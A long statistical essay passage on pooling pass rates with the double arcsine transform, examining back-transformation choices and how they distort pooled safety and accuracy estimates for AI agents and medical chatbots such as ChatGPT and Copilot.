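In an evaluation, this could make a difference in run length look like a difference in behaviour. If one prompt was tried 20 times and another 2,000 times, part of the distance between their angles comes from that difference in attempts. The estimated τ² may then be too large, which gives more weight in a random-effects average to the short runs, whose angles the transform has moved most.

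### Equal runs and large runs

If all runs have the same number of attempts, they share one curve, so the order can't reverse. The pooled angle lies between the lowest and highest angles, so converting it back with N set to that number of attempts gives a rate between the lowest and highest pass rates. Runs with equal pass rates have equal angles and pool to exactly that rate.

Large samples help too, because the curves move closer together as n grows. How much they help depends on the pass rate. The table shows the difference between each run's angle and the single arcsine, in standard errors of that run.

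| Attempts | Difference at a 10% pass rate | In standard errors | Difference for a perfect run | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0516 | 0.33 | 0.153 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.0065 | 0.13 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.0 |

At a 10% success rate, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error in proportion to 1/√n, so the difference soon becomes negligible relative to the standard error. When every attempt succeeds, both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the difference stays at about one standard error regardless of the number of attempts.

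With large runs, the reversals become trivial in practice. A perfect run of 1,000 attempts still ranks just below a run with 9,998 passes out of 10,000, but their pass rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the runs with 3 and 25 attempts. Abdulmajeed, Chivese and Doi (2025), in *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis*, accept that the curves differ but consider the effect too small to matter, based on simulations with at least 2,500 people per sample. Many agent evaluations have far fewer attempts per run.

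Röver and Friede concede that the problem may matter less when the samples are all large or all of similar size, but answer that the single arcsine avoids it at any size. None of their objections applies to a single sample. Similarly, Lin and Xu see a use for arcsine transforms in presenting each study's own estimate and interval, but don't recommend them for combining studies.

### The warning in metafor

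Viechtbauer, who maintains metafor, came to oppose the transform gradually. In *Using Metafor package*, Viechtbauer (2010) told a user that Miller's inverse was "a bit messy, but it works just fine", and explained how to apply it with the harmonic mean. After the Nepal article appeared, an earlier version of metafor's page on Miller's data mentioned "some concerns with bias" in the conversion. It cited only Schwarzer and colleagues and tied the concerns to the harmonic mean, which left open whether another N would work.

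In early 2022, a researcher asked in the mailing-list thread *Meta-analysis of prevalence data* (Ruszkowski, 2022) how to use a different N in metafor. Viechtbauer replied that he "definitely would avoid" the double arcsine transform altogether, because the regular arcsine comes close to it without the same problems. In *Metafor*, Viechtbauer (2024) gave another user the same advice and cited Röver and Friede and the Nepal article.

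On the current metafor page, Viechtbauer strongly advises against pooling proportions with the double arcsine transform. He suggests the single arcsine transform or a random-effects logistic regression instead, although metafor can still compute the double arcsine.

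## The inverse-variance repair and its defence

Defenders of the double arcsine transform accept that the zero it gave for the Nepal surveys is nonsensical, but they blame the harmonic mean, not the transform. Barendregt, Doi and colleagues proposed a different plug-in sample size in *Meta-analysis of prevalence* (2013), six years before the Nepal article appeared. Doi has since defended it on a software forum, in a journal reply and in a simulation study.

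### One over the pooled variance

On the doubled scale, which leaves out the ½, the angle for a run of n attempts has a variance of 1/(n+0.5). One over that variance is therefore almost exactly the number of attempts. Barendregt and colleagues apply the same step to the pooled angle and set N to one over its variance, v. Under the common-effect model, this gives

$$N=\frac{1}{v}=\sum_i (n_i+0.5),$$

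which is the total number of attempts plus a half for each run. The inverse-variance convention thus treats the pooled angle as though one large run had produced it. For Miller's four samples, N becomes 57 instead of 10.99, and the pooled rate rises from 0.360 to 0.369. The raw counts give 0.364, so neither choice does badly there.

The rule also has a safeguard for rates near 0 and 1. The analyst first converts the pooled angle to a provisional rate p′ with sine squared, then calculates Np′ and N(1−p′), the expected successes and failures in a sample of N. If either number is below 2, the analyst reports p′. Otherwise, the analyst uses Miller's formula with the new N. The analyst also sets the interval's lower limit to 0 if the expected successes are below 2, and its upper limit to 1 if the expected failures are below 2.

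This prevents the false zero, because the rule switches to sine squared long before the expected number of successes is low enough for Miller's formula to reach zero. But the estimate jumps at the cut-off. With exactly two expected successes, Miller's formula gives a rate about 23% below sine squared, so two nearly identical datasets can get noticeably different estimates.

### The Nepal surveys under the new rule

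Doi argued for the rule in December 2020 in *metan*, a forum thread where David Fisher had announced a new version of a meta-analysis command for the statistics program Stata. The new version used the harmonic mean and returned zero for the five Nepal surveys. Doi reported that MetaXL, the Excel add-in that implements the 2013 rule, gave 1.99 infections per 1,000 for the same data. Fisher added the rule to the command as an option.

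Doi and Xu made the argument in a journal the following year. They complained that Schwarzer and colleagues had not fully investigated other ways of converting back and were "apparently unaware" of the 2013 work. They were partly right, since Schwarzer and colleagues didn't test the 2013 article's choice of N, but they did cite the article and discuss its preference for the double arcsine over the logit. Doi and Xu also doubted that anyone should pool surveys of this kind by meta-analysis at all, since weights based on sampling error may be wrong for estimating how common a disease is in a population.

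In 2025, Abdulmajeed and colleagues, including Doi, reanalysed the five surveys with a third pooling model, IVhet. It keeps the weights of the common-effect model but widens the interval when the surveys appear to differ. The table compares their result with MetaXL's and with the common-effect result that the rule implies for the same counts.

| Model | N under the rule | Infections per 1,000 (95% interval) |
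|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 234,463 | 1.95 (1.77 to 2.13) |
| Random-effects | about 17,000 | 1.99 (1.37 to 2.72) |
| IVhet | about 11,450 | 1.908 (1.184 to 2.800) |

All three are sensible, and the first is almost identical to the single arcsine's result, so the repair works for the Nepal example.

Abdulmajeed and colleagues go further and present the example as evidence that the double arcsine is better than the logit, which gave 1.964 (0.951 to 4.050) under the same model. The logit's interval is wider, but its estimate is nearer to the overall rate of 1.949 per 1,000 (457 infections in 234,460 people). The double arcsine's estimate is below that rate mainly because N has fallen to 11,450. The transform also exaggerates the differences between these surveys, which artificially widens its interval.

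### The 2025 simulation

One dataset can't show how well a method works in general, so Abdulmajeed and colleagues simulated many. For each true rate, they drew sample sizes uniformly between 2,500 and 12,500 and the number of cases from the binomial distribution. They grouped the samples into meta-analyses of ten studies, all with the same true rate. Each of three scenarios had 20 true rates and 10 meta-analyses per rate, which gives 200 meta-analyses per scenario. They pooled each meta-analysis twice with the IVhet model, once using the double arcsine with the inverse-variance convention and once using the logit.

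| True rates | Coverage, double arcsine | Coverage, logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.105% | 94.5% | 86% |
| 10% to 87% | 95% | 95% |
| 99.892% to 99.99% | 95% | 87.5% |

At the extremes, the double arcsine also gave narrower intervals and estimates closer to the true rate. Each scenario had 200 meta-analyses, so each coverage figure is uncertain by several percentage points, but a gap of 7.5 or 8.5 points on the same data is too large to attribute to chance.

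The low-rate test was demanding in that, at a true rate of 0.01%, a sample of 7,500 people contains 0.75 cases on average. Many of the simulated studies therefore had no cases, and the logit needed its added constant. An evaluator who is measuring a very rare behaviour with thousands of attempts per run, and choosing only between these two transforms, has good reason to prefer the double arcsine.

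### What the simulation did not compare

Few critics of the double arcsine recommend the method it beat in the 2025 simulation. Schwarzer and colleagues prefer the binomial mixed model, or the single arcsine for analysts who want a weight for each study. Röver and Friede also favour the single arcsine. The simulation includes neither alternative. It also omits the harmonic mean, so it can't show how much of the good coverage comes from the new N.

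The sample sizes are a second limit. Every simulated study had at least 2,500 people, and the largest could be at most five times as big as the smallest, whereas the largest Nepal survey was about 7,500 times as big as the smallest. Barendregt and colleagues had simulated smaller studies in 2013, with 20 to 180 people each and a true rate of 5%. In those simulations, the double arcsine did slightly better than the logit on most measures and much better on bias, but the only other method compared was the untransformed rate.

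Abdulmajeed and colleagues base their reply to Röver and Friede on how much the transformed value changes with sample size when the rate stays nearly constant. They found that it ranged from 0.416 to 0.423 on the doubled scale, a difference of 0.007. That change is negligible for samples in the thousands, but the doubled value changes by 0.103, about fifteen times as much, between a run with 1 pass in 10 attempts and one with 1,000 in 10,000.

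Röver and Friede give their own counterexample, using the two Nepal surveys whose order the transform reverses. Under the inverse-variance convention, N is 17,234 and the pooled rate is 0.00194, which is just above the higher of the two observed rates and so cannot be a weighted average of them.

The excess is trivial in practice. The interval around that estimate runs from about 0.0013 to 0.0027, and no reader would act differently on 0.00194 than on 0.00193. The example matters because it shows that the repair doesn't change the forward step. In reply to Ruszkowski, Röver called the repair "a kind of workaround" and wasn't sure it would work generally.

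### Why the total is the wrong size

When all the runs have the same pass rate, the suitable N under common-effect weights is roughly the average run size. The rule instead uses the total size of all k runs, which is about k times too large, so it removes only about 1/k of the distortion the transform introduced.

For large runs this hardly matters, because they have so little distortion to remove. The four evaluation sets, which have 10 to 10,000 attempts and each have a pass rate of 10%, pool to 10.0% under the rule, compared with 8.9% using the harmonic mean.

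The rule can fail when many of the runs are short. In the earlier example, 100 runs of ten attempts and one run of 1,000 all had a pass rate of 10%. The rule sets N to about 2,050 and returns 11.6%, with an interval from 10.3% to 13.1%, which is entirely above 10%.

### Ten perfect runs

The clearest failure occurs even when all runs are the same size. Suppose an agent makes ten runs of five attempts and passes every one. On the doubled scale, each run's value is the arcsine of √(5/6) plus the arcsine of 1, which is 2.721, so their mean is also 2.721. The harmonic mean of the run sizes is 5, and Miller's formula with N = 5 returns exactly 100%.

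The inverse-variance convention sets N to 10 × 5.5, or 55. Sine squared gives a provisional rate of 95.6%, which implies 55 × 0.0436, or 2.4, expected failures. That is above the cut-off of 2, so Miller's formula applies. The sine of 2.721 is 0.4082 and its reciprocal is 2.4495, so the term containing N is (0.4082 − 2.4495)/55, or −0.0371. Adding this to the sine gives 0.3711 for the inner bracket. One minus the square of 0.3711 is 0.8623, and the square root of that is 0.9286. Because the cosine is negative, the formula adds 0.9286 to 1 and then halves the sum, which gives a rate of 96.4%.

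The pooled pass rate is thus lower than the pass rate of every run in the pool. Switching to sine squared wouldn't have helped, since that gives 95.6%, and more evidence doesn't help either.

| Perfect runs of five | Total passes | N under the rule | Pooled pass rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 of 25 | 27.5 | 95.6% (86.3% to 100%) |
| 10 | 50 of 50 | 55 | 96.4% (89.4% to 99.96%) |
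| 20 | 100 of 100 | 110 | 96.0% (91.4% to 99.0%) |
| 100 | 500 of 500 | 550 | 95.7% (93.9% to 97.3%) |

The estimate rises between five runs and ten because the rule stops using sine squared at the ninth run. Each perfect run after that lowers the estimate. With 500 passes and no failures, the rule gives an estimated failure rate of about one in 23 and an upper limit of 97.3% on the pass rate. The exact interval for the same data is 99.3% to 100%.

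In the simulation study, Abdulmajeed and colleagues found that coverage for single samples improved when they moved the count 0.15 away from the limit in samples where none or all were cases. They suggest doing this as standard, but it makes the result worse in the agent example. Each perfect run would count as 4.85 passes out of 5, and the ten runs would pool to 91.7%, with an interval from 82.6% to 97.8%.

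By the same arithmetic, an agent that never takes a harmful action in 500 attempts, split into runs of five, would get a pooled rate of 4.3%, which is the opposite of the Nepal failure.

### Short runs with mixed results

It would be unfair to judge the rule only on ten identical runs, because real runs of a fallible agent vary, and variation changes the comparison. The three runs of twenty with 16, 18 and 20 passes have an overall pass rate of 90%. The inverse-variance convention gives 91.1%, which is closer than the harmonic mean's 92.4%.

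This has a systematic cause. The stretched ends of the angle scale raise the average angle of mixed runs, which partly offsets the pull toward the middle. Miller's formula therefore overcorrects when N is the size of a single run, and a larger N makes the correction smaller.

For an agent with a true pass rate of 90% that makes 100 runs of ten attempts, the exact binomial probabilities give an average angle, with the ½, of 1.233. This converts to 92.5% with the harmonic mean, N = 10, and to 89.1% with the inverse-variance rule's N of 1,050. Intervals from the harmonic-mean convention would contain the true rate about 35% of the time, compared with about 84% for the inverse-variance convention.

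For short runs with a realistic mix of passes and failures, the repair improves on the rule it replaces. Its coverage is still well below 95%, and adding runs makes it worse, because the interval narrows without its centre moving toward the true rate. With 1,000 runs of ten, coverage under the new rule is about 11%. This problem couldn't have shown up in a simulation with at least 2,500 people per study, because at that size the bias is a small fraction of the standard error.

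### When one over the variance stops counting attempts

The rule treats one over the variance as a sample size, which holds under the common-effect model. Under a random-effects model, the variance of the pooled angle also includes τ², the spread between runs. The manual for Stata's official *meta summarize* command gives the weights in that form. With k runs, N can then never exceed k/τ², however many attempts each run contains. This is why N for Nepal fell from 234,463 to about 17,000 when only the model changed.

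Four automated test sets of 10,000 attempts each make a sharper example. Suppose an agent takes some harmful action 4, 25, 100 and 400 times in them. That is 529 events in 40,000 attempts, but the rates differ so much that one over the pooled variance is only 160. Sine squared gives a provisional rate of 0.87%, so a sample of 160 would contain 1.4 events on average. The rule therefore reports 0.87%, with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of 2.6%. (The overall rate is higher, at 1.3%, because averaging angles gives less influence to the set with 400 events.)

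A lower limit of zero is hard to defend when the action occurred in every set. The cut-off is meant to detect a shortage of events, but here it was triggered by disagreement between sets. The harmonic mean would give an N of 10,000, which is the right number for the conversion because the sets are of equal size.

Stata's official command uses the harmonic mean by default and offers the inverse variance as an option, alongside the geometric and arithmetic means. But its formula only clips angles outside the permitted range and doesn't include the switch to sine squared. For these four sets it would give 0.59%, about a third lower than the result from the full rule in the metan command, although a report could label either result "double arcsine, inverse variance". Lin and Xu had listed the inverse variance in 2020 as one of several candidates for the overall sample size, which is "not well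 defined" in a meta-analysis. Xu also co-wrote the 2021 defence with Doi.

### Getting the scale right

The rule works only with a variance from the doubled scale. Because metafor keeps the factor of ½, 1/v, where v is its pooled variance, is about four times the number of attempts, so an analyst working on that scale should use 1/(4v) instead. In 2017, a user trying to reproduce MetaXL's results in metafor ran into this mismatch and wrote to Viechtbauer.

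An N that is four times too large often has little effect on the estimate, because it only moves the result toward sine squared. The IVhet estimate for Nepal would rise from 1.91 to 1.94 infections per 1,000. The error matters more for the cut-offs, because an expected count of 0.5 would be calculated as 2 and the safeguard would not be triggered. The opposite mistake, dividing by four when the variance is already on the doubled scale, makes N too small and lowers the Nepal estimate to 1.78.

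Researchers still disagree about which conversion is standard. *Incidence, Prevalence, and Risk Factors of Dog Bites in Pediatric Populations*, a review protocol from August 2026, specifies the harmonic mean, with a logit analysis as a check. *Occurrence and Severity of Mental Health Disorders Among Patients*, a cancer review from September 2026, used sine squared. Its final version is due to switch to metafor or a Stata command, on the assumption that both implement the variance-based conversion, but in metafor, at least, the analyst has to supply N.

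## Chatbot answers pooled as 100% safe

Reviewers have also pooled real data resembling the constructed example of ten perfect runs. In *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy* (April 2026), Ramadanov, Penchev and colleagues combined studies in which experts rated ChatGPT's answers about keyhole hip surgery. They used the double arcsine transform and reported that 100% of the answers were safe, with a 95% interval from 97.1% to 100%. The lower limit is too high for the number of answers pooled.

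The review covers eight studies. Each put 10 to 30 questions to ChatGPT and had 2 to 10 raters, mostly orthopaedic surgeons, grade the answers. Two studies tested two configurations each, so there are ten data sets. The ChatGPT versions ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Because the studies used different rating scales, the reviewers classed each answer as acceptable or not. An answer was acceptable if it scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, or received one of the top two grades on a four-level scale. Each question counts once, however many raters graded the answer.

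The reviewers pooled results for six qualities separately, using a random-effects model. The table shows their results next to the overall share of acceptable answers, calculated by summing their counts.

| Quality | Data sets | Acceptable answers | Overall share | Pooled rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 160 of 194 | 82.5% | 88.6% (74.5% to 98.0%) |
| Completeness | 9 | 147 of 184 | 79.9% | 83.8% (69.5% to 94.6%) |
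| Relevance | 6 | 114 of 114 | 100% | 100% (98.2% to 100%) |
| Safety | 4 | 69 of 69 | 100% | 100% (97.1% to 100%) |
| Readability | 5 | 77 of 104 | 74.0% | 87.9% (60.8% to 100%) |
| Clarity | 5 | 101 of 125 | 80.8% | 90.4% (65.1% to 100%) |

Where some answers failed, the pooled rate is well above the overall share that passed. The gap is largest for readability, at 14 percentage points. About half of it comes from the random-effects weights, which, as is normal for this model, give the two largest and worst data sets less influence than their 60 answers would have in a simple total. The other half comes from averaging on the angle scale, which is stretched near 100%.

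The review's abstract also gives 100% for readability and clarity, which contradicts the main results. Both figures would be 100% without the study by Gültekin and colleagues, since every other data set has a perfect score for both.

### Reconstructing the safety result

Three studies supplied the four safety data sets. Ayık, Ercan and colleagues (2025) put 20 questions to GPT-4o. Özbek, Ertan and colleagues (2025) put 25 questions to GPT-4 in *ChatGPT Can Offer at Least Satisfactory Responses to Common Patient Questions*. Slawaska-Eng, Bourgeault-Gagnon and colleagues (2025) put one set of 12 questions to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *ChatGPT-3.5 and -4 provide mostly accurate information when answering patients’ questions*.

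Ramadanov and colleagues report the counts and the final figures but not the steps in between, so the steps below are an independent reconstruction from the counts.

| Data set | Safe / questions | Transformed value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayık and colleagues, GPT-4o | 20 / 20 | 1.4608 | 82 |
| Özbek and colleagues, GPT-4 | 25 / 25 | 1.4721 | 102 |
| Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 12 / 12 | 1.4303 | 50 |
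| Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, GPT-4 | 12 / 12 | 1.4303 | 50 |

The weights sum to 284 and the weighted values to 412.97, so the pooled value is 1.4541, with a standard error of 1/√284, or 0.0593. The four angles differ only because the data sets differ in size, and these differences are tiny compared with the standard errors. The estimate of τ² is therefore zero, and the random-effects model gives the same result as the common-effect model.

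The harmonic mean of the four sizes is

$$N=\frac{4}{1/20+1/25+1/12+1/12}=15.6.$$

A sample of 15.6 can produce an angle of at most 1.4467. The pooled angle and its upper limit are both above that, so Jeong's proposed rule converts both to exactly 100%.

The lower limit on the angle scale is 1.4541 − 1.96 × 0.0593, or 1.3378. With N = 15.6, the inner bracket of Miller's formula is 0.3353, and the formula gives 97.1%, which is the published limit.

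The same check works for the relevance result. Its six perfect data sets have 20, 20, 25, 12, 12 and 25 questions. Their pooled angle is 1.4592, with a standard error of 0.0462, and N is 17.3. The lower limit converts to 98.2%, which also matches the published value. The match is good evidence that the reviewers used the harmonic mean, as the R package meta does. For safety, setting N to the total of 69 would have given a lower limit of 95.3%.

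### The exact interval for 69 out of 69

The exact interval needs no angles and no normal approximation. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives the equations that define it. For a 95% interval, the lower limit L is the pass rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%. When all n attempts pass, no other result is as good, so the equation reduces to

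$$L^{n}=0.025,\qquad L=0.025^{1/n}.$$

For 69 safe answers out of 69, L is 94.8%. The data are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.2%, or one unsafe answer in 19, whereas the published interval implies at most 2.9%, or one in 35. A lower limit of 97.1% would have required 126 safe answers out of 126.

Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, lists the same limits for medical cases in which no event has occurred. The upper limit is 5.5% for 65 cases and 5.1% for 70, and it falls to 1% at about 350.

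Some statisticians consider the exact interval too cautious, because its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate and often higher. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that with no failures, the interval has 97.5% confidence. The software still allows a 2.5% chance that the true failure rate is above the upper limit, but the rate can't be below the lower limit of zero. Allowing the whole 5% above the upper limit would lower that limit for 69 answers from 5.2% to 4.2%, which is still well above 2.9%.

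### Why the normal approximation is too narrow

If ChatGPT's true rate of safe answers were 97.1%, the published limit, the chance of 69 safe answers in a row would be 0.971 to the power of 69, or about 13%. At the limit of a 95% interval, that chance should be 2.5%.

The interval calculation assumes that the pooled angle follows a normal distribution. A normal distribution has no upper limit, and values more than 1.96 standard errors above the true one are rare. But the pooled angle has a maximum, set by the sizes of the data sets, which it reaches when every answer is safe. When failures are rare, a large share of possible results land on that maximum, so the distribution has a spike at its upper end where a normal curve would have a thin tail. At a true rate of 97.1%, the 69 answers would contain two failures on average, so finding none would not be unusual.

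The nominal variance is too large when so few failures are expected, so a wrong standard error doesn't explain the short interval.

The same thing happens with a single run, so pooling isn't the cause either. For 20 passes out of 20, metafor's worked example gives a lower limit of 91.6%, while the exact limit is 83.2%. For a perfect run of n answers, when n is large, the double arcsine interval allows a failure rate of up to about 1.7/n, and the exact interval allows up to about 3.7/n. The review's two limits, 2.9% for 69 answers and 1.8% for 114, work out to 2.0/n and 2.1/n.

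A chatbot that gave unsafe answers to 3% of such questions would still answer all 69 safely about 12% of the time. The interval would then start at 97.1% and exclude the true safe rate of 97%, so coverage at that rate can't exceed 88%.

A chart of the results can hide the problem. The documentation for *metaprop*, the function in meta that pools proportions, lists the exact interval as the default for individual studies, but the function always uses the normal approximation for the pooled interval with this transform. Under those defaults, a data set with 12 safe answers out of 12 would have an interval starting at 73.5%, and the pooled interval beneath it would start at 97.1%. Readers would naturally attribute the whole increase to the extra data, although part of it comes from the change of method.

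### The rule of three

A reader can catch this error without software. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule of three to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. The rule gives a one-sided 95% limit, so its value is slightly below the two-sided exact limit.

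| Result | Published upper limit on failures | Rule of three | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 69 of 69 | 2.9% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Relevance, 114 of 114 | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

If an evaluation saw no failures in n independent attempts and its 95% interval stops well short of 3/n, the interval is too narrow.

The rule also shows that 69 answers reveal little about rare failures. A chatbot that gave one unsafe answer in 100 would get a perfect score on 69 questions half the time. Bland calculates that it takes 229 cases to have a 90% chance of seeing an event that rare.

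### Problems that no transform can mend

The exact interval is correct for 69 independent answers that share one true rate of safety. The answers in this review fit that description less well than a reader would expect from the counts.

It isn't clear that anyone rated safety directly. Ayık and colleagues had ten surgeons score relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and no surgeon gave any answer less than 4 out of 5. The review counts all 20 answers as safe, although safety was not one of the criteria. Özbek and colleagues used a single four-level scale for accuracy, and Slawaska-Eng and colleagues also graded accuracy. In a conference abstract on the same experiment, *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Performance in Answering Patients’ Questions Relating to Femoroacetabular Impingement Syndrome* (2025), Slawaska-Eng and colleagues add that the experts judged no response "unsafe or requiring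 substantial clarification". The two counts of 12 out of 12 may come from this. If so, an answer needed one of the top two grades to count as accurate but only had to avoid the bottom grade to count as safe.

By that standard, a fourth study might belong in the pool. AlShehri and colleagues graded ten GPT-3.5 answers from A to D for accuracy and completeness, and one got a D, according to a summary in *What The Papers Say*. The review lists safety among the qualities they rated, but its table of counts has no safety figure for them. If the D counted as unsafe, the pooled total would be 78 safe answers out of 79, or 98.7%. The double arcsine transform with the harmonic mean would give 99.9%, making the pooled failure rate about a ninth of the observed one. Its lower limit would be 96.2%, compared with an exact lower limit of 93.1%.

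The 69 answers also cover at most 57 different questions, because Slawaska-Eng and colleagues used the same 12 for both models. If one version of ChatGPT fails a question, the next may well fail it too. Bowyer and colleagues warn that language model evaluations often have correlated questions and outputs, which violates the independence assumption behind standard intervals. The exact interval also assumes independence. If the two versions always succeeded or failed together, the second set of 12 answers would add no information, and the exact lower limit for the remaining 57 would be 93.7%. The metaprop function has an option for several estimates from one study, but by default it estimates the extra variation from differences between results, and perfect data sets have almost none.

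Patients use one version of ChatGPT at a time, while the pooled rate mixes three. Separating them leaves much less evidence about each.

| Version | Safe answers | Exact lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12 of 12 | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 | 37 of 37 | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 | 83.2% |

Ramadanov and colleagues report no heterogeneity in safety (an I² of 0%), but this doesn't justify combining the versions, because small data sets with perfect scores can't show a difference even if there is one. A model with a true rate of 92% would get 12 out of 12 more than a third of the time. Some answers did fail on accuracy. Slawaska-Eng and colleagues found that 75% of GPT-3.5's answers and 92% of GPT-4's were in the top two grades, although with 12 questions the difference was not statistically significant.

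The choice of questions matters most, because researchers selected them instead of sampling at random from what patients ask. Ayık and colleagues started with 100 questions that Google suggested, and two researchers merged similar ones until 20 were left. In two of the six relevance data sets, which supplied 45 of the 114 relevant answers, ChatGPT wrote the questions it then answered. Ramadanov and colleagues rate all eight studies at high risk of bias for how they selected questions. They also acknowledge that the safety ratings didn't cover complex or high-risk situations.

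Harder questions have already produced an unsafe answer. *ChatGPT delivers mostly satisfactory but occasionally inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers* (Banke, Fickert and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 15 questions that surgeons ask while learning the operation. Fourteen answers were at least satisfactory, although some needed substantial clarification. The remaining answer, on patient positioning, recommended lying on the side as the standard for learners. All eight raters gave it the lowest grade, reserved for answers that could realistically lead to harm. Banke and Ramadanov co-wrote both this study and the review.

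## Published pooled accuracies of language models and classifiers

The choice of N does most damage when pass rates are close to 0 or 1, as in the hip-surgery review. Most published accuracies are further from the ends, and for those a short formula gives the size of the effect. Near a pass rate p, a small change in an angle changes its squared sine by 2√(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying this by the transform's pull toward the middle of the scale, (1−2p)/(4(N+1)√(p(1−p))), gives the gap between sine squared and Miller's formula for the same pooled angle:

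$$p_{\text{sine squared}}-p_{\text{Miller}}\approx\frac{1-2p}{2(N+1)}.$$

With N = 30, the gap is zero at a pass rate of 50%, 0.8 percentage points at 75% and 1.3 points at 90%. Sine squared gives the lower figure at 75% and 90%. The approximation is less accurate near 0% and 100%, but good enough to check most published results.

### GPT-4o's labels for research data

*Identifying Biomedical Entities for Datasets in Scientific Articles* (Giuliani, Benadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could label the data behind cancer research papers with terms such as genes and cell lines. The model suggested terms from the full text and checked them against PubTator, a database of biomedical terms. It then reread the text for terms from the research group's own list. An author of each paper reviewed the suggestions in an interview and marked the wrong ones.

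The 23 articles produced 604 terms. The pooled precision, the share of suggested terms that were correct, was 98% (94% to 100%). Giuliani and colleagues chose the double arcsine transform because each article had few terms and many of the proportions were close to 1. One of those colleagues, Guido Schwarzer, was lead author of the 2019 article on the Nepal surveys, where he and his coauthors called it mandatory to repeat the conversion with other sample sizes. Giuliani and colleagues don't mention such a check or give N in their methods section.

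If N was near the average of 26 terms per article, the pooled angle behind the 98% converts to about 96.5% with sine squared and about 97% with the inverse-variance convention. A smaller N would widen the gap. The estimated error rate rises from 2% to 3% or more, which is a large relative change, but the practical conclusion stays the same because the researchers want a tool whose suggestions a scientist confirms, and such a tool is useful at either error rate.

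Giuliani and colleagues attribute the "vast majority" of the errors behind the second result to two articles that reported clinical trials. GPT-4o had labelled these articles with terms from the laboratory research that they cited as background. Without them, the pooled precision was 100% (99% to 100%), but a few of the remaining terms were probably wrong too, since "vast majority" implies that some errors were in other articles.

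A pooled precision of 100% does not rule out errors. Suppose each of the 21 remaining articles had 26 terms, and three articles had one wrong term each. The overall precision would be 543 out of 546, or 99.5%, with an exact interval from 98.4% to 99.9%. The double arcsine transform with N = 26 would give 99.9% (99.0% to 100%), which rounds to the published figures. The half-point difference is small, but many readers will take 100% to mean that GPT-4o made no mistakes.

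Differences between articles matter more than either conversion. In the full set, I² was 76%, so sampling error explained only about a quarter of the variation in observed results. With 26 terms per article, this implies a standard deviation between articles of roughly 0.17 radians, so the true precision for a new article could be as low as about 70%. The two clinical trials suggest which articles are at risk of low precision.

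GPT-4o's suggestions also vary from run to run. Giuliani and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times on one article and got between 37 and 59 terms each time. On average, two runs shared 46% of the terms that appeared in either. The pooled analysis has one run per article, so it can't separate this variation from real differences between articles.

### Copilot's interval from 14% to 100%

*Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) pooled 39 studies and found an overall accuracy of 63.7% (60.3% to 67.1%). The smallest set had seven questions, so the harmonic mean can't be below 7. By the formula above, converting back with sine squared would lower the estimate by at most 1.7 points, half the distance from the estimate to either limit. This wouldn't change the review's conclusion that chatbots are only moderately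 accurate and shouldn't make clinical decisions on their own.

Microsoft's Copilot had the highest pooled accuracy of any chatbot, 75.25%, but its interval ran from 14.01% to 100%. An interval that wide could look like another failure of the back-transformation.

The cause is the number of data sets. The text mentions seven Copilot evaluations, but the table of included studies has only two rows labelled Copilot. One study reported 87% on 20 questions and the other 72.6% on 259. Rounded to whole answers, these are 17 out of 20 and 188 out of 259 correct, and a random-effects analysis of those two counts reproduces the published figures.

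The two angles are 1.1512 and 1.0188. The estimated τ² is 0.0022, and the pooled angle is 1.0426 with a standard error of 0.0508. I² is 24.9%, as published. The harmonic mean of the sample sizes, 20 and 259, is 37.1, and Miller's formula with that N gives a pooled accuracy of 75.25%.

Dashti and colleagues must have calculated the interval with a t distribution instead of a normal one, as the Hartung-Knapp method does. The t distribution allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread between data sets from only a few of them. It has k − 1 degrees of freedom for k data sets, so with two data sets the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.71 instead of 1.96. The interval therefore extends 0.646 radians on either side of the pooled angle, from 0.397 to 1.688. The upper limit is beyond the end of the scale, so it becomes 100%, and the lower limit converts to 14.0%.

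| Calculation for the same two data sets | Copilot's accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| t distribution, N = 37.1 | 75.2% (14.0% to 100%) |
| t distribution, sine squared | 74.6% (14.9% to 100%) |
| Normal distribution, N = 37.1 | 75.2% (65.9% to 83.6%) |

Changing the conversion has little effect, while changing the distribution shrinks the interval from 86 points to 18. The wider interval is arguably more appropriate, since two results are weak evidence of how a third would turn out. That interval doesn't support the review's ranking of Copilot alongside ChatGPT-4 as the most accurate chatbot.

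The labelling of chatbots could have changed a conclusion of the review, although the back-transformation could not. Copilot was formerly Bing Chat, and Dashti and colleagues state in their methods that they treat the two as one product. But their table has two rows for Copilot and ten for Bing, and the Bing accuracies range from 26% to 75%. Pooling all twelve rows in the same way gives about 64% (53% to 75%), which is no better than the average for all chatbots.

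An accuracy of 87% on 20 questions would be 17.4 correct answers, so it must be an average of graded or repeated answers. The binomial variance assumes that each attempt passes or fails, so it doesn't describe an average of partial marks.

### Trials within studies

Many of the studies in the dental review tested several chatbots on the same questions, and the review pools each result separately. If the questions in a study are easy, all of its chatbots will tend to do well, so treating their results as independent overstates the amount of evidence.

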